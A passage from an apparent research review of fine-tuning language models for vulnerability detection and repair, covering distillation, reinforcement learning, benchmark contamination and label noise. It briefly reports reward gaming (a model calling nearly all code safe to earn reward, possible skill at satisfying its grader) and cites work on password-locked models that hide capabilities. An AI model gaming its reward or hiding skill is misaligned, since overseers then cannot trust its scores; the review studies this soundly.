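The odds of an explanation are P/(1 − P), where P is the probability the student assigns to it, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The second term shrinks as the student's odds for the correct explanation rise relative to its odds for the flawed one. On C code, a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 76.8, compared with 70.8 for one trained on only the correct explanations from the same five languages. The teacher, prompted in four ways, never scored above 66.7. A student can outperform its teacher because the teacher had the label and the CVE description when it wrote the explanations, but not when it judged the test functions.

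Showing the teacher the answer can also harm the student. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, compared explanations written with the answer in view against correct explanations that the teacher wrote unaided. A student trained on the unaided explanations scored about three times as high. The student trained on explanations written with the answer in view learned to mention CVE numbers and weakness types that had no basis in the code it was given, because it was imitating a teacher that had information the student would never get.

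Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, asked two teacher models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, about each function eight times and kept the shortest correct analysis. When every attempt failed, they tried again with written advice on how to analyse that weakness type, which yielded about 30 percent more usable data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the resulting set of roughly 13,000 functions, and it outscored both teachers on the paper's tests. A version trained on the same task without the reasoning did worse, especially on weakness types missing from the training data.

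Nie and colleagues think the training data taught the student model knowledge it lacked. They note that in earlier work on mathematics and general coding, student models learned well even from teacher solutions with wrong answers, presumably because they already had the knowledge and needed only the habit of reasoning. Discarding wrong answers helped in vulnerability detection, so they infer that the student lacked the knowledge there. This is plausible, but their experiment discarded wrong answers and added written advice at the same time, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The advice is better evidence of teaching because it let the student learn from cases that both teachers had failed to solve alone.

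### Rewarding correct analysis

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own analyses and training strengthens the successful ones. Li, Yu and Wang used a method called GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. A second model, acting as judge, gives an answer a reward r of +1 if it identifies the true cause of the flaw and −1 if it does not. Each answer then receives an advantage:

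advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers are right, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so the right answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that function. The method therefore depends on skills the model already shows sometimes. This is why Li, Yu and Wang first tuned their backbone, Qwen3-4B, on a teacher's explanations. When they skipped that stage, the final model was significantly worse.

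Their training set had 15,594 samples, and they scored models on pairs. A model passed if it identified the flaw in the vulnerable version and did not report it in the patched one:

| Model | Pairs passed in one attempt | Pairs passed at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untuned | 7.5% | 22.2% |
| Tuned on explanations | 15.0% | 34.6% |
| Tuned, then trained by reinforcement learning | 21.1% | 47.0% |
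| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 21.6% | 42.0% |

With eight attempts, the untuned model did about as well as the fully trained model did with one. This is what we would expect if training elicited existing skill, turning occasional successes into reliable ones. But with eight attempts, the trained model solved more than twice as many pairs as the untuned model, so it also solved many that the untuned model had missed every time. That is some evidence of new skill, but it isn't conclusive, because the untuned model might have solved more of those pairs with 80 or 800 attempts.

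The choice of reward mattered a great deal. When Li, Yu and Wang rewarded the model for naming the right weakness type, it learned to call nearly everything safe, because "safe" is easier to get right than the exact type of a flaw. Nie and colleagues had hit the same problem and abandoned reinforcement learning.

Li, Yu and Wang also tested the earlier specialised models on their pairs. R2Vul passed 3.8 percent of them and VulnLLM-R 5.1 percent, both below the untuned Qwen3-4B. Those models have different backbones and were trained on data in different formats, so the low scores do not prove that tuning made them worse. However, Qwen3-4B fell to 5.4 percent when trained with R2Vul's method. High scores on ordinary test sets apparently do not always carry over to pairs.

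### Does a small dataset elicit or teach?

If fine-tuning mostly elicits skills the model learned in pretraining, a few examples should produce most of the gain, and the choice of vulnerabilities should matter little. If it teaches new skills, scores should keep rising with more examples, especially for the weakness types in the training data.

Fine-tuning on a few examples can be enough to bring out a skill that a model has but doesn't show. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tested this on models trained to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning recovered most of the hidden performance without the password, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) suggests a possible reason, based on experiments with simplified tasks.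 Fine-tuning often left the original skill intact and added a thin "wrapper" that changed when the model used the skill, so removing a few weights or neurons could bring the old behaviour back.

Llama's response to six random examples fits this pattern, and so does a comparison across Zibaeirad and Vieira's datasets. Qwen3-4B scored 47.6 percent after tuning on Devign and 47.1 percent after tuning on VDISC, which has almost 50 times as many functions. Tuning can also change how often a model labels code vulnerable without adding any skill. On the 2025 samples, the Llama model tuned on PrimeVul labelled all the code safe when asked an open question, while the one tuned on VDISC correctly labelled 97 percent of the vulnerable code but only 2 percent of the patched code. The same backbone took on opposite biases from different datasets, although Zibaeirad and Vieira attribute such biases mainly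 to the backbone.

Studies that vary the size of one dataset give less consistent results. *Weakly Supervised Vulnerability Localization via Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) trained a detector on 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent of its data, and detection improved at every step, as we would expect if the data teaches the skill. *Smart Cuts* (2025) tuned CodeBERT on ten increasing fractions of Big-Vul, Devign and DiverseVul, and concluded that a considerable part of the data can make the model worse. In *To Err is Machine* (2024), tuning the much larger StarCoder2-7B on PrimeVul lowered its performance on balanced data and raised it by only 1.2 percent on imbalanced data. Even steady improvement is ambiguous, because the model could be learning more of the dataset's quirks. That is the likelier explanation on Big-Vul, where most of the vulnerable labels are wrong.

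The small amount of information in the labels also favours elicitation over teaching. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a formal way to separate the two, based on description length, the number of bits needed to record something. As a rough calculation along those lines, a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so a balanced version of PrimeVul with 14,000 functions supplies at most 14,000 bits, less than two kilobytes. That could be enough to select which of a model's existing concepts to use, but it is very little for building those concepts from nothing. Explanations can carry far more information, which makes it more plausible that distillation teaches.

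The results for particular weakness types are mixed. When Zibaeirad and Vieira tested detection, Qwen3-4B improved almost equally on types that the training labels covered and types they did not, as elicitation predicts. When they tested whether models could name the type, two of their three backbones improved by 33 percentage points on the five types labeled in VDISC, the tuning dataset, and not at all on the rest. This is weak evidence of teaching. The older test set contained only 15 samples of those five types, so the gain amounts to five more correct answers. A model that had only learned to choose its answers from a shorter list would also improve on the types in that list.

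The clearest evidence that further training teaches a model about security comes from using much more text. Foundation-Sec-8B is Llama 3.1 8B with continued pretraining on about 5.1 billion tokens of security writing, more than 20 times the size of PrimeVul. According to *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), it matches the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on security tasks. *Primus* (2025) also continued pretraining an 8-billion-parameter Llama on security text and raised its overall score on seven security benchmarks. Each prompt included five solved examples, so the gain is unlikely to come from the model learning the test format. But such tests mostly measure what a model knows about security. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025), for instance, relies on multiple-choice questions. A model could learn many facts about buffer overflows and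 still miss the one in the FreeBSD routine.

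## Does the learned skill hold on code the model has not seen?

The Llama 3.1 detector that scored 0.97 on Big-Vul scored only 0.77 when its developers trained and tested it on PrimeVul. Both scores come from functions the developers kept out of training. These scores measure skill on new code only if those functions are actually new, their labels are right, and the mix of vulnerable and safe code resembles what a user would scan. Most vulnerability datasets fail at least one of these conditions.

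### What inflates a score

The simplest problem is that some test functions also appear in the training set. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, the paper that introduced PrimeVul, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that this was true of 18.9 percent of the vulnerable test functions in CVEfixes and 12.7 percent in Big-Vul, ignoring differences in spacing. Random splits also leak in a less obvious way. When a developer repairs the same mistake in several functions with one commit, a random split scatters those functions across the training and test sets. PrimeVul avoids this by sorting commits by date, training on the oldest 80 percent and testing on the newest 10 percent.

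Testing a model on a second dataset doesn't guarantee that the code is new to it, because the datasets are built from many of the same commits. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) compared seven datasets and found that 69.8 percent of PrimeVul's vulnerabilities also appear in DiverseVul.

Wrong labels also distort scores on datasets other than Big-Vul, and nobody knows exactly how many labels are wrong. Ding and colleagues examined 50 of Devign's "vulnerable" functions and judged only 24 percent of them vulnerable, although security researchers had labelled the commits by hand. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, checked 100 functions from the same dataset and accepted 68 as vulnerable. The results may differ partly because Ding and colleagues rejected functions whose flaw was spread over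 several functions. A detector's true performance on Devign is hard to know when careful reviewers disagree this much.

Project style is harder to measure. The public version of Devign covers two projects, FFmpeg and QEMU, and Linux dominates newer collections. If one project supplies most of the vulnerable examples and another most of the safe ones, a model can lower its training loss by recognising a project's macros and naming habits. It will still score well as long as the test functions come from the same projects. Ding and colleagues cite the DiverseVul experiments, in which detectors generalised poorly to projects missing from the training data. *SBVUL* (2026), which still uses PrimeVul's pairs, takes at most ten from each project so that a few large projects don't dominate.

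### False alarms when vulnerabilities are rare

Suppose 1 percent of the functions in a program are vulnerable, and a detector flags 90 percent of the vulnerable functions and 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 functions, 100 are vulnerable, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 safe functions. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, about 8 percent, are right. In general,

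share of alarms that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of functions that are vulnerable, t is the share of vulnerable functions flagged and f is the share of safe functions flagged. On a balanced test set, where p is one half, 90 percent of the same detector's alarms would be right. To make even half of them right when p is 1 percent, f would have to fall from 10 percent to 0.9 percent.

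Ding and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter measure. They set the detector's threshold so that it flags no more than 0.5 percent of safe functions, then count the vulnerabilities it misses. Their results for StarCoder2, an open code model with 7 billion parameters, show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | F1 | Missed at 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
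| Big-Vul | Big-Vul | 96.2% | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| Big-Vul | PrimeVul | 97.1% | 3.1% | 96.8% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 97.0% | 18.1% | 89.6% |

When the model trained on Big-Vul was tested on PrimeVul, its accuracy rose but its F1 fell sharply. A program that labeled everything safe would have reached 97.3 percent accuracy on PrimeVul, higher than any version of StarCoder2.

Researchers often quote the fall in F1 from 68 to 3, but it has several causes. PrimeVul has different labels, newer code and a smaller share of vulnerable functions, and a smaller share lowers F1 even if t and f stay the same. The last row is a fairer guide to what the model could learn, but the result is still poor. In a program where 1 percent of functions are vulnerable, that detector would miss nine in ten vulnerabilities, and only about 17 percent of its alarms would be correct.

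### Telling a flaw from its fix

Risse and Böhme built VulnPatchPairs to test whether detectors respond to the flaw itself. They took Devign's vulnerable functions and added the patched version of each, for a total of 26,200 functions. Six models trained on ordinary Devign data averaged 65.7 percent accuracy on the ordinary test and 43.4 percent on the pairs. A score below 50 percent on the pairs means a model flagged patched functions more often than vulnerable ones. This could happen if developers often fixed the same function more than once, because the patched version in one pair might then appear in the training set as the vulnerable version before a later fix. Training on pairs raised accuracy on new pairs to 59.8 percent, but those models scored only 55.9 percent on the ordinary test.

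Risse and Böhme also tried edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged, such as renaming a parameter or adding a comment. These edits lowered accuracy on Devign by 2.5 points on average. That is much smaller than the drop on pairs, but it is about a fifth of the models' lead over a program that always answers "safe". When they added edited functions to the training data, the models regained most of the lost accuracy on the same kind of edit but none on other kinds.

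PrimeVul's paired test uses only pairs whose vulnerable and fixed versions share at least 80 percent of their text. Ding and colleagues found that GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, judged both versions correctly in 12.9 percent of the pairs, while random guessing got 22.7 percent.

That comparison makes GPT-4 look worse than it was. Random guessing gets many pairs right, but it gets about as many exactly backwards. Pairs that receive the same verdict twice add equally to t and f, so they cancel out when one is subtracted from the other:

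t − f = share of pairs right − share of pairs reversed

GPT-4 reversed 8.3 percent of the pairs, which leaves a gap of 4.6 percentage points between how often it flagged vulnerable code and how often it flagged patched code. Random guessing would give a gap of about zero, so GPT-4 had a slight ability to tell flaws from fixes, mostly hidden because it often flagged both versions. StarCoder2 had a gap of only 1.1 points after tuning on PrimeVul. The gap is useful for comparing the later studies because a model can't widen it simply by flagging code more or less often.

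### The same flaws beside different safe code

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, examined what fine-tuning teaches by changing only the safe examples. They merged DiverseVul, PrimeVul and the C and C++ part of CVEfixes, then built two datasets around the same 24,747 vulnerable functions. One adds the patched versions of those functions, and the other adds unrelated safe functions. They used LoRA to tune five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset, once to give a bare verdict and once to explain their reasoning first. The results for Qwen3-8B are typical:

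| Safe code in training | Safe code in test | Answer | Vulnerable code flagged | Safe code flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | Verdict | 84.4% | 22.8% | 61.6 |
| Unrelated | Patched | Verdict | 97.5% | 94.4% | 3.1 |
| Patched | Patched | Verdict | 72.4% | 62.5% | 9.9 |
| Unrelated | Unrelated | Reasoning | 61.2% | 26.7% | 34.5 |
| Unrelated | Patched | Reasoning | 63.4% | 59.7% | 3.7 |
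| Patched | Patched | Reasoning | 49.3% | 43.0% | 6.3 |

When training and testing both used unrelated safe code, the five verdict-only models had F1 scores between 78 and 84. On patched code, the same models flagged 94 to 95 percent of the safe functions as vulnerable. Their F1 scores there were about 72 or 73, roughly what a model would get by answering "vulnerable" every time (about 72). Huang and colleagues call this failure the "semantic trap", in which models learn what vulnerable functions look like without learning what makes them vulnerable.

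The second row probably exaggerates the failure. Both test sets draw on the same pool of vulnerable functions, yet the model caught 84.4 percent of them in one test and 97.5 percent in the other. The most likely explanation is that Huang and colleagues split the two datasets separately, so most vulnerable functions in the patched test were already in the model's training set. If so, the model recognised functions it had seen labelled "vulnerable" and still flagged them after a small patch. That would still be surface recognition, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would treat a pair it had not seen. The third row avoids this problem and shows a gap of about 10 points, which is small but not zero.

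Huang and colleagues credit explicit reasoning with reducing false alarms on patched code, which fell from 94 to 60 percent for Qwen3-8B. But the share of vulnerabilities caught fell almost as much, so the gap between the two rates grew by less than a point. Reasoning made the model answer "vulnerable" less often without making it much better at distinguishing vulnerable code from patched code. Better training explanations might have helped more. GPT-5.4, the teacher model, could see the label and the commit message when it wrote them, and Li, Yu and Wang had found that explanations written with the answer visible teach a student model to invent evidence.

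The researchers also tested Qwen3-8B before tuning, using its built-in reasoning mode. Compared with that baseline, tuning with explanations widened the gap on unrelated code from 7 points to 34.5, but on patched code only from 3 points to 6. So the model mostly learned to pick out the kind of function that tends to have vulnerabilities. That could help a reviewer decide where to look first, but it can't confirm that a particular flaw is present or that a patch has removed it.

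Two further checks partly support this reading. Edits that preserved a program's behaviour lowered the verdict-only models' F1 by 4 to 7 points, but lowered the reasoning models' F1 by little more than one point. The verdict-only models also did better when the patch had changed more of the code. Qwen3-8B's accuracy, for example, rose from 54 percent on nearly identical pairs to 64 percent on the most heavily changed ones. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that small changes are harder for any reader to judge, and the correlation between the size of the change and accuracy across individual pairs was below 0.1 for every model.

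### A test on the Linux kernel

Zibaeirad and Vieira made surface clues less useful by testing on manually checked kernel code. Their benchmark, CWE-Trace, released in June 2026, contains 834 samples: the vulnerable and patched versions of code for 417 Linux kernel CVEs, which cover 74 weakness types. Two reviewers removed unrelated edits and kept the definitions and neighbouring functions a reader would need. In CVE-2024-41010, for example, the kernel used a yes-or-no flag where it needed a counter. The code that sets the flag looks harmless until the reader checks the flag's type in another file.

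The benchmark divides its samples into 628 from pre-2025 CVEs and 206 from 2025 CVEs. Zibaeirad and Vieira tested eight models without vulnerability tuning, then tuned Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on five datasets each. They asked every model two questions about each sample, an open one and one that named a weakness to look for. The overall score averages the results on the two questions and gives the older and newer samples equal weight.

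The best score was 52.1 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It came from CodeLlama, an older code model with no vulnerability tuning. The best of the 15 tuned models, Qwen3-4B trained on LineVul, scored 50.4 percent.

A score near 50 can come from a model that guesses evenly or from one that gives nearly everyone the same answer. To separate these cases, the researchers use a bias index:

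bias = accuracy on vulnerable code − accuracy on safe code

A model that flags 95 percent of vulnerable samples and 93 percent of patched ones is right about 95 percent of the first group and 7 percent of the second. Its score is the average, 51 percent, and its bias is 88 points. If a model answers every question, both measures follow from t and f, written as percentages:

score = 50 + (t − f)/2

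bias = t + f − 100

Training that only makes a model say "vulnerable" more often can raise t and f together. The bias then moves and the score stays where it was, which is what Zibaeirad and Vieira mean by calibration without comprehension. Some of their results:

| Model | Tuned on | Score | Bias, CVEs to 2024 | Bias, 2025 CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | – | 52.1% | +67.8 | +55.3 |
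| GPT-4.1-mini | – | 50.6% | −85.5 | −89.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | – | 49.9% | +94.8 | +90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 50.6% | −41.4 | −53.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PrimeVul | 48.6% | −92.4 | −94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | VDISC | 49.7% | +86.3 | +95.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | LineVul | 50.4% | −52.9 | −46.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | LineVul | 48.5% | −98.6 | −95.1 |

Each model's bias is similar on old and new samples, so the bias is stable. Zibaeirad and Vieira also argue that the bias is hard to change by tuning, but the two tuned Llama models have opposite biases, which is evidence against that. They say tuning often amplifies DeepSeek-R1's tendency to flag code as vulnerable, yet all five tuned versions lean towards "safe". The DeepSeek rows are also not a before-and-after comparison, because the untuned model has 7 billion parameters and the tuned one has 32 billion.

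CodeLlama's small lead comes largely from one condition. When the prompt named the weakness, CodeLlama flagged 92 percent of the vulnerable 2025 samples and 79 percent of the patched ones, a gap of nearly 14 points. On the older samples, which are three times as numerous, the gap was below 4 points. CodeLlama ranked first of 23 models, so some of its lead is probably luck.

More context didn't help the models either. Untuned models averaged 46.2 percent on the 2025 samples that involved one function and 44.1 percent on those that involved several, but too few samples involved several functions for the difference to mean much. Conventional tools also failed. Semgrep, a static analyser that searches for known patterns, found 0.3 percent of the older vulnerabilities and none of the newer ones.

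The tuned models also scored near chance on a balanced check with data like that used for tuning, even on the training split, so they had apparently learned very little that could carry over to the kernel. The experiment is good evidence against this particular recipe, a single pass over noisy labels with LoRA. It is much weaker evidence about whether a skill that a model has learned holds on unseen code.

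Naming the type of weakness was no easier than detecting it. The paper's abstract reports that models ranked the exact type first in under 1.3 percent of cases. The body gives 14.7 percent for GPT-4.1-mini on the 2025 samples, so the lower figure can't describe all the results, though it may refer to the older samples. The 2025 samples cover only 19 types, which makes the task easier. Scores were higher for naming the broad family of weakness, with StarCoder2 reaching 61.0 percent on the 2025 samples. But 60.2 percent of those samples belong to a single family, mistakes in managing a resource over its lifetime, so a model could nearly match StarCoder2 by giving that answer every time.

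### Contamination

In CWE-Trace, 59.6 percent of the CVEs up to 2024 also appear in at least one of the tuning datasets. This contamination (test material already in the training data) didn't help the tuned models, though it should have if they had memorised the answers. Qwen3-4B, tuned on LineVul, gained 33 points on CVEs that the dataset covered and 36 points on the others.

Matching CVE numbers can greatly overstate how much of a test a model has seen, because a fix often touches several functions and a dataset lists them all under the same CVE. Zibaeirad and Vieira compared the functions themselves. For all eight overlapping CVEs that they verified in LineVul, the vulnerable function was only in the held-out part of the dataset, and the model had trained on safe functions from the same fixes.

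They also estimate that 84 percent of the overlapping samples gave the model no usable memory of the answer. But they list only 88 samples with the wrong weakness type and 49 from LineVul, which makes at most 137 of the 281 overlapping samples, or 49 percent.

A more basic limit of this comparison is that contamination matters because it inflates scores, and almost every score here was at chance. The result therefore doesn't show that contamination is harmless for a detector that scores 80 or 90 percent on a public dataset. Pretraining contamination is also harder to exclude than the 2025 split suggests, because a CVE number shows when someone assigned it, and the fix may have been public before then.

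### Cases where skill carries over

Better training data seems to help models on unseen code. Li, Bui and colleagues built BenchVul, a test of 25 dangerous weakness types with equal numbers of vulnerable and repaired functions. After training on Big-Vul, the small code model UniXcoder scored 77.6 percent on that dataset but only 51.9 percent on BenchVul. After training on TitanVul, a cleaned merger of seven public datasets, it scored 58.4 percent on held-out TitanVul functions and 76.7 percent on BenchVul. Training on all the public data combined, without that cleaning, gave 64.7 percent on BenchVul, so more data did not make up for its mixed quality.

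A model that does better on another dataset's test than on its own should raise some suspicion. The researchers selected BenchVul's examples so that a reader can understand each flaw from a single function, which is often impossible with flaws in real code. Claude also wrote some of the examples where real ones were scarce. Adding similar synthetic code to the training data raised UniXcoder's score to 87.4 percent, but the same method had produced part of the test. The result on BenchVul's C and C++ functions is more useful for comparison with other studies. UniXcoder scored 70.6 percent on them after training on PrimeVul alone, flagging 82 percent of the vulnerable functions and about 40 percent of the repaired ones. The 41-point gap between those two rates is hard to explain if PrimeVul teaches only surface patterns.

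*VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) directly challenges the kernel results because it also started from Qwen3-4B. The researchers used the same two training stages as *From SFT to RL*, but their reward also covered locating the flaw. They gave the model definitions and functions up to two calls away. They tested it on the most recent tenth of their patches and scored pairs by the same strict rule. On the earlier measure, pairs right minus pairs reversed, the score rose from 3.7 points in the untuned model to 12.0 after tuning and 16.4 after reinforcement learning.

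That is a real improvement in telling flaws from fixes in a model of only 4 billion parameters, and it suggests that much of the kernel failure came from the training recipe. Li, Yu and colleagues also report that the improvement extends to CVEs patched after the models' training data ended. Still, the final model passed only 22.6 percent of pairs. They present it as competitive with DeepSeek-V3.1, which is about 150 times larger and passed 22.5 percent. But DeepSeek reversed fewer pairs, so its gap between passed and reversed pairs was wider, at 20.6 points. The model that graded answers during training also graded the test, so some of the gain may be skill at satisfying that grader.

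Other reports of successful transfer are harder to interpret. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes a training method by Safdar and colleagues whose performance fell only 4 to 6 percent on datasets it had not trained on. Because the public datasets overlap so much, a small drop is weak evidence of transfer unless the datasets have been checked for shared functions. Even if the test functions are new, two datasets mined in the same way can share the same labelling mistakes, and a model that has learned those mistakes will appear to transfer well.

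### Larger models and agents

The CWE-Trace experiment is too narrow to support the conclusion in the paper's abstract that current language models lack reliable security reasoning for systems software, whatever the fine-tuning strategy. Apart from GPT-4.1-mini, whose size OpenAI has not published, the models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters. All of them answered zero-shot prompts (prompts without worked examples), and none could use tools. The only tuning method was LoRA, at one rank. Zibaeirad and Vieira acknowledge most of these limits in the body of the paper, where they restrict their conclusions to zero-shot prompting and LoRA tuning and say that agents might do better.

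The wider claim does not apply to frontier agents, the strongest current models working with tools over many steps. These agents find real flaws in systems software, including a FreeBSD flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited on its own. An agent can open the file that defines a type, follow a call into another function, and run the program to see whether a suspected flaw makes it crash. Running the program helps most with false alarms. In the example with 1,080 alarms, a detector that discarded every alarm it couldn't reproduce would remove most of the 990 false ones, along with any real flaws it couldn't trigger.

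Agents still raise false alarms. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) compared two general-purpose agents, five specialised detectors built on language models, and four static analysers on a benchmark of 265 known vulnerabilities, and the agents found the largest share. On real projects, the agents produced fewer warnings than the other tools, but some were still wrong. Many of the specialised detectors' problems came from incomplete knowledge of how library functions behave, which a model tuned on isolated functions has little chance to learn.

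## Does learning one defensive task help with the others?

A model needs much the same understanding of the code to spot the missing length check in the FreeBSD routine, name the type of flaw, point to the faulty line or write the patch, so training on one of these tasks could help with the others. A direct test would be to tune a model on one task alone and compare it with the untuned backbone on another. Researchers have rarely done this. Most train on several tasks and test one, or train and test each task separately, so the evidence for transfer between tasks is largely indirect.

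### Training on several tasks at once

Du, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization-Enhanced Code Vulnerability Detection via Multi-Task Instruction Fine-Tuning*, trained a model called VulLLM to detect, locate and explain vulnerabilities. They took the vulnerable lines from security patches and had GPT-4 write the explanations, given those lines and the CVE description. They tested only detection, so their experiment can show whether learning to locate and explain flaws helps a model detect them, but not the reverse.

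Their control was the same backbone, CodeLlama-13B, tuned on detection alone. They trained both versions with and without a further change, which replaced 10 percent of the names in the training code with random ones. The table gives F1 averaged over six datasets:

| Tasks in training | Original names | Some names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Detection only | 63.5 | 60.4 |
| Detection, localisation and explanation | 64.6 | 66.5 |

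Du and colleagues report that removing the extra tasks lowered F1 by 9.3 percent, which is the difference in the right-hand column. With the original names, the extra tasks added only 1.1 points. Replacing names hurt the model trained on detection alone, and much of the reported benefit came from avoiding that harm. Allowing longer inputs raised the number of extra-task examples from 694 to 2,138, but average F1 rose by less than half a point.

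The main results also leave out the untuned CodeLlama and report only F1, which can rise just because a model labels more code as vulnerable. They are weak evidence that training the model to locate and explain flaws helped it recognise them.

Many later systems combine tasks in a similar way. *Security Vulnerability Detection with Multitask Self-Instructed Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) trained a model on detection, explanation and repair, and again tested it on detection. The test used vulnerabilities from after the backbone model's training cut-off, so the model is less likely to have memorised the answers. In their survey, Kaniewski and colleagues list other combinations, such as identifying both the weakness type and the vulnerable lines, and describe multi-task training as an effective way to improve generalisation. That conclusion mostly concerns detection and classification,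 because few of these systems had to write a patch.

Sultana and colleagues covered a wider range of tasks. They tuned ten models for detecting flaws, rating their severity, rating how hard they are to exploit, and repairing them, then tested each tuned model on its own task. Their untuned controls were the instruction-following versions of the models, whereas the tuning started from the base versions. Because no model tuned for one task was tested on another, the results cannot show transfer. They do show that a model's rank on one task poorly predicts its rank on another. Codestral came third at detection, with an F1 of 0.79, and last at rating severity, with 0.63. Qwen2.5-7B was the worst detector but scored 0.76 on severity.

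The repair results are harder to interpret because Sultana and colleagues scored patches by how closely they resembled the developer's patch, without running them. Tuning improved all ten models on one measure of resemblance, CodeBERTScore, but made four of them worse on another, BLEU-4. The researchers conclude that such measures are inadequate.

Detection and classification also seem to be only loosely connected. In Zibaeirad and Vieira's kernel experiment, the backbone that was hardest to improve at detection gained the most at classifying weaknesses by broad family.

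### From finding the line to fixing it

Localisation and repair seem more closely related, since a model has to locate a flaw before it can fix it. Tuning for localisation works fairly well. *Multitask-based Evaluation of Open-Source LLM on Software Vulnerability* (2024) reports that tuning raised CodeLlama-7B's F1 on this task from 0.08 to 0.50. The tuned model found 40 percent of the vulnerable lines, and 69 percent of the lines it flagged were vulnerable. Most lines in a vulnerable function are harmless, so even the untuned control had an accuracy of 88 percent.

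Knowing a flaw's location clearly helps with repair. VRepair's score had halved without the marked line, and *PATCHEVAL* (2025) found a smaller effect in three newer models that had no repair tuning. The models fixed an average of 46.3 vulnerabilities without a location, 54.3 with the right one and 42.7 with a wrong one. On those averages, a tool that supplied locations would help overall if it were right more than about 31 percent of the time. But the prompt supplied the location in these tests, so they don't show that a model trained to locate flaws becomes better at fixing them.

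LineJLocRepair comes closer to testing that, because its developers trained one model to both locate and repair vulnerabilities. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports that it located vulnerable lines with 99 percent accuracy and did 12 percent better at repair than VulRepair. Both figures are less impressive than they look. A model can have high line accuracy while finding almost nothing, as CodeLlama's 88 percent shows, and VulRepair's own published score depended heavily on test examples that were also in its training set. The fair comparison would be with the same model trained on repair alone.

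### Repairing variants of a known flaw

A model that has learned to repair one kind of flaw should also be able to repair a slightly different version of it. In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, Garg, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested this on 14 models that had not been tuned for repair, using 15 real vulnerabilities in Java programs and 41 artificial variants. Each variant changed the repaired function so that the repair no longer worked. For example, one developer's fix had added a condition to stop an endless loop, and the variant altered that condition so that the loop could run forever again.

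Each model had one attempt per flaw and saw only the vulnerable function. A patch counted as successful if the program compiled and passed the tests that reproduced the original failure. Between them, the models repaired 8 of the 15 real vulnerabilities but only 10 of the 41 variants. Every model had a lower success rate on the variants, including the best two, Mixtral 8x7B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

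Garg and colleagues interpret the gap as a failure to generalise beyond familiar vulnerabilities. This may well explain part of it, because the real fixes had been public for years and the models could have memorised some of them. But the variants are spread unevenly across vulnerabilities. Ten belong to one vulnerability and seven to another, and no model repaired any of those 17, which account for more than half of all the failures on variants. A variant may also be harder to repair because it contains an incorrect check that looks right, whereas the original had no check.

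Tuning for repair does not clearly solve the problem. *A Multi-Dataset Evaluation of Models for Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) tuned CodeBERT and CodeT5 on one dataset at a time and tested them on that dataset and on others. The models improved mostly on data similar to the training set. Both models are small and old, and different datasets are a harder test than variants of one flaw. Nobody seems to have tuned a current model on a set of repairs and compared it with the untuned model on controlled variants of the same flaws.

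Models can also apply repair experience to new programs without any change to their weights. The system in *Learning from Repair Experience* (2026) saves lessons from its earlier repairs and puts them in later prompts. With lessons from the PATCHEVAL benchmark, Qwen3.5-Plus repaired 34 of 79 vulnerabilities in a separate Java collection, three more than without the lessons (a relative improvement of 9.67 percent). Qwen3-Max gained two repairs with the same lessons. These gains are encouraging but too small to be strong evidence.

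### SVEN and secure code writing

Detection and repair start from existing code, while a model that writes new code has to avoid introducing the flaw. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) showed that a small dataset can influence whether it does. The paper's method, SVEN, used 803 pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The pairs covered nine weakness types in Python, C and C++. He and Vechev checked the fixes by hand and removed unrelated edits. Training on a collection 19 times larger without that checking gave worse results.

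SVEN leaves the model's weights alone. It trains two prefixes, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code. A prefix is a sequence of numbers that the model processes as if it were earlier text, and it adds only about 0.1 percent to the model's size. The training concentrates on the tokens that the security fix changed. For each such token x, one part of the loss compares the prefix that matches the program's label with the other prefix:

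loss = −log [P(x | matching prefix) / (P(x | matching prefix) + P(x | other prefix))]

Suppose x belongs to a length check that appears only in the repaired version. If the model gives x the same probability under both prefixes, the loss is 0.69. If it gives x a probability of 0.6 under the secure prefix and 0.2 under the other, the loss falls to 0.29. A second part of the loss trains the model to predict the changed tokens well when given the matching prefix. A third keeps the model's predictions on unchanged code close to those of the original model, so that the code it writes still works.

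He and Vechev tested code writing, with the original model as the control. The main backbone was CodeGen, a code model with 2.7 billion parameters. CodeQL, a static analyser, judged whether each program that compiled was secure:

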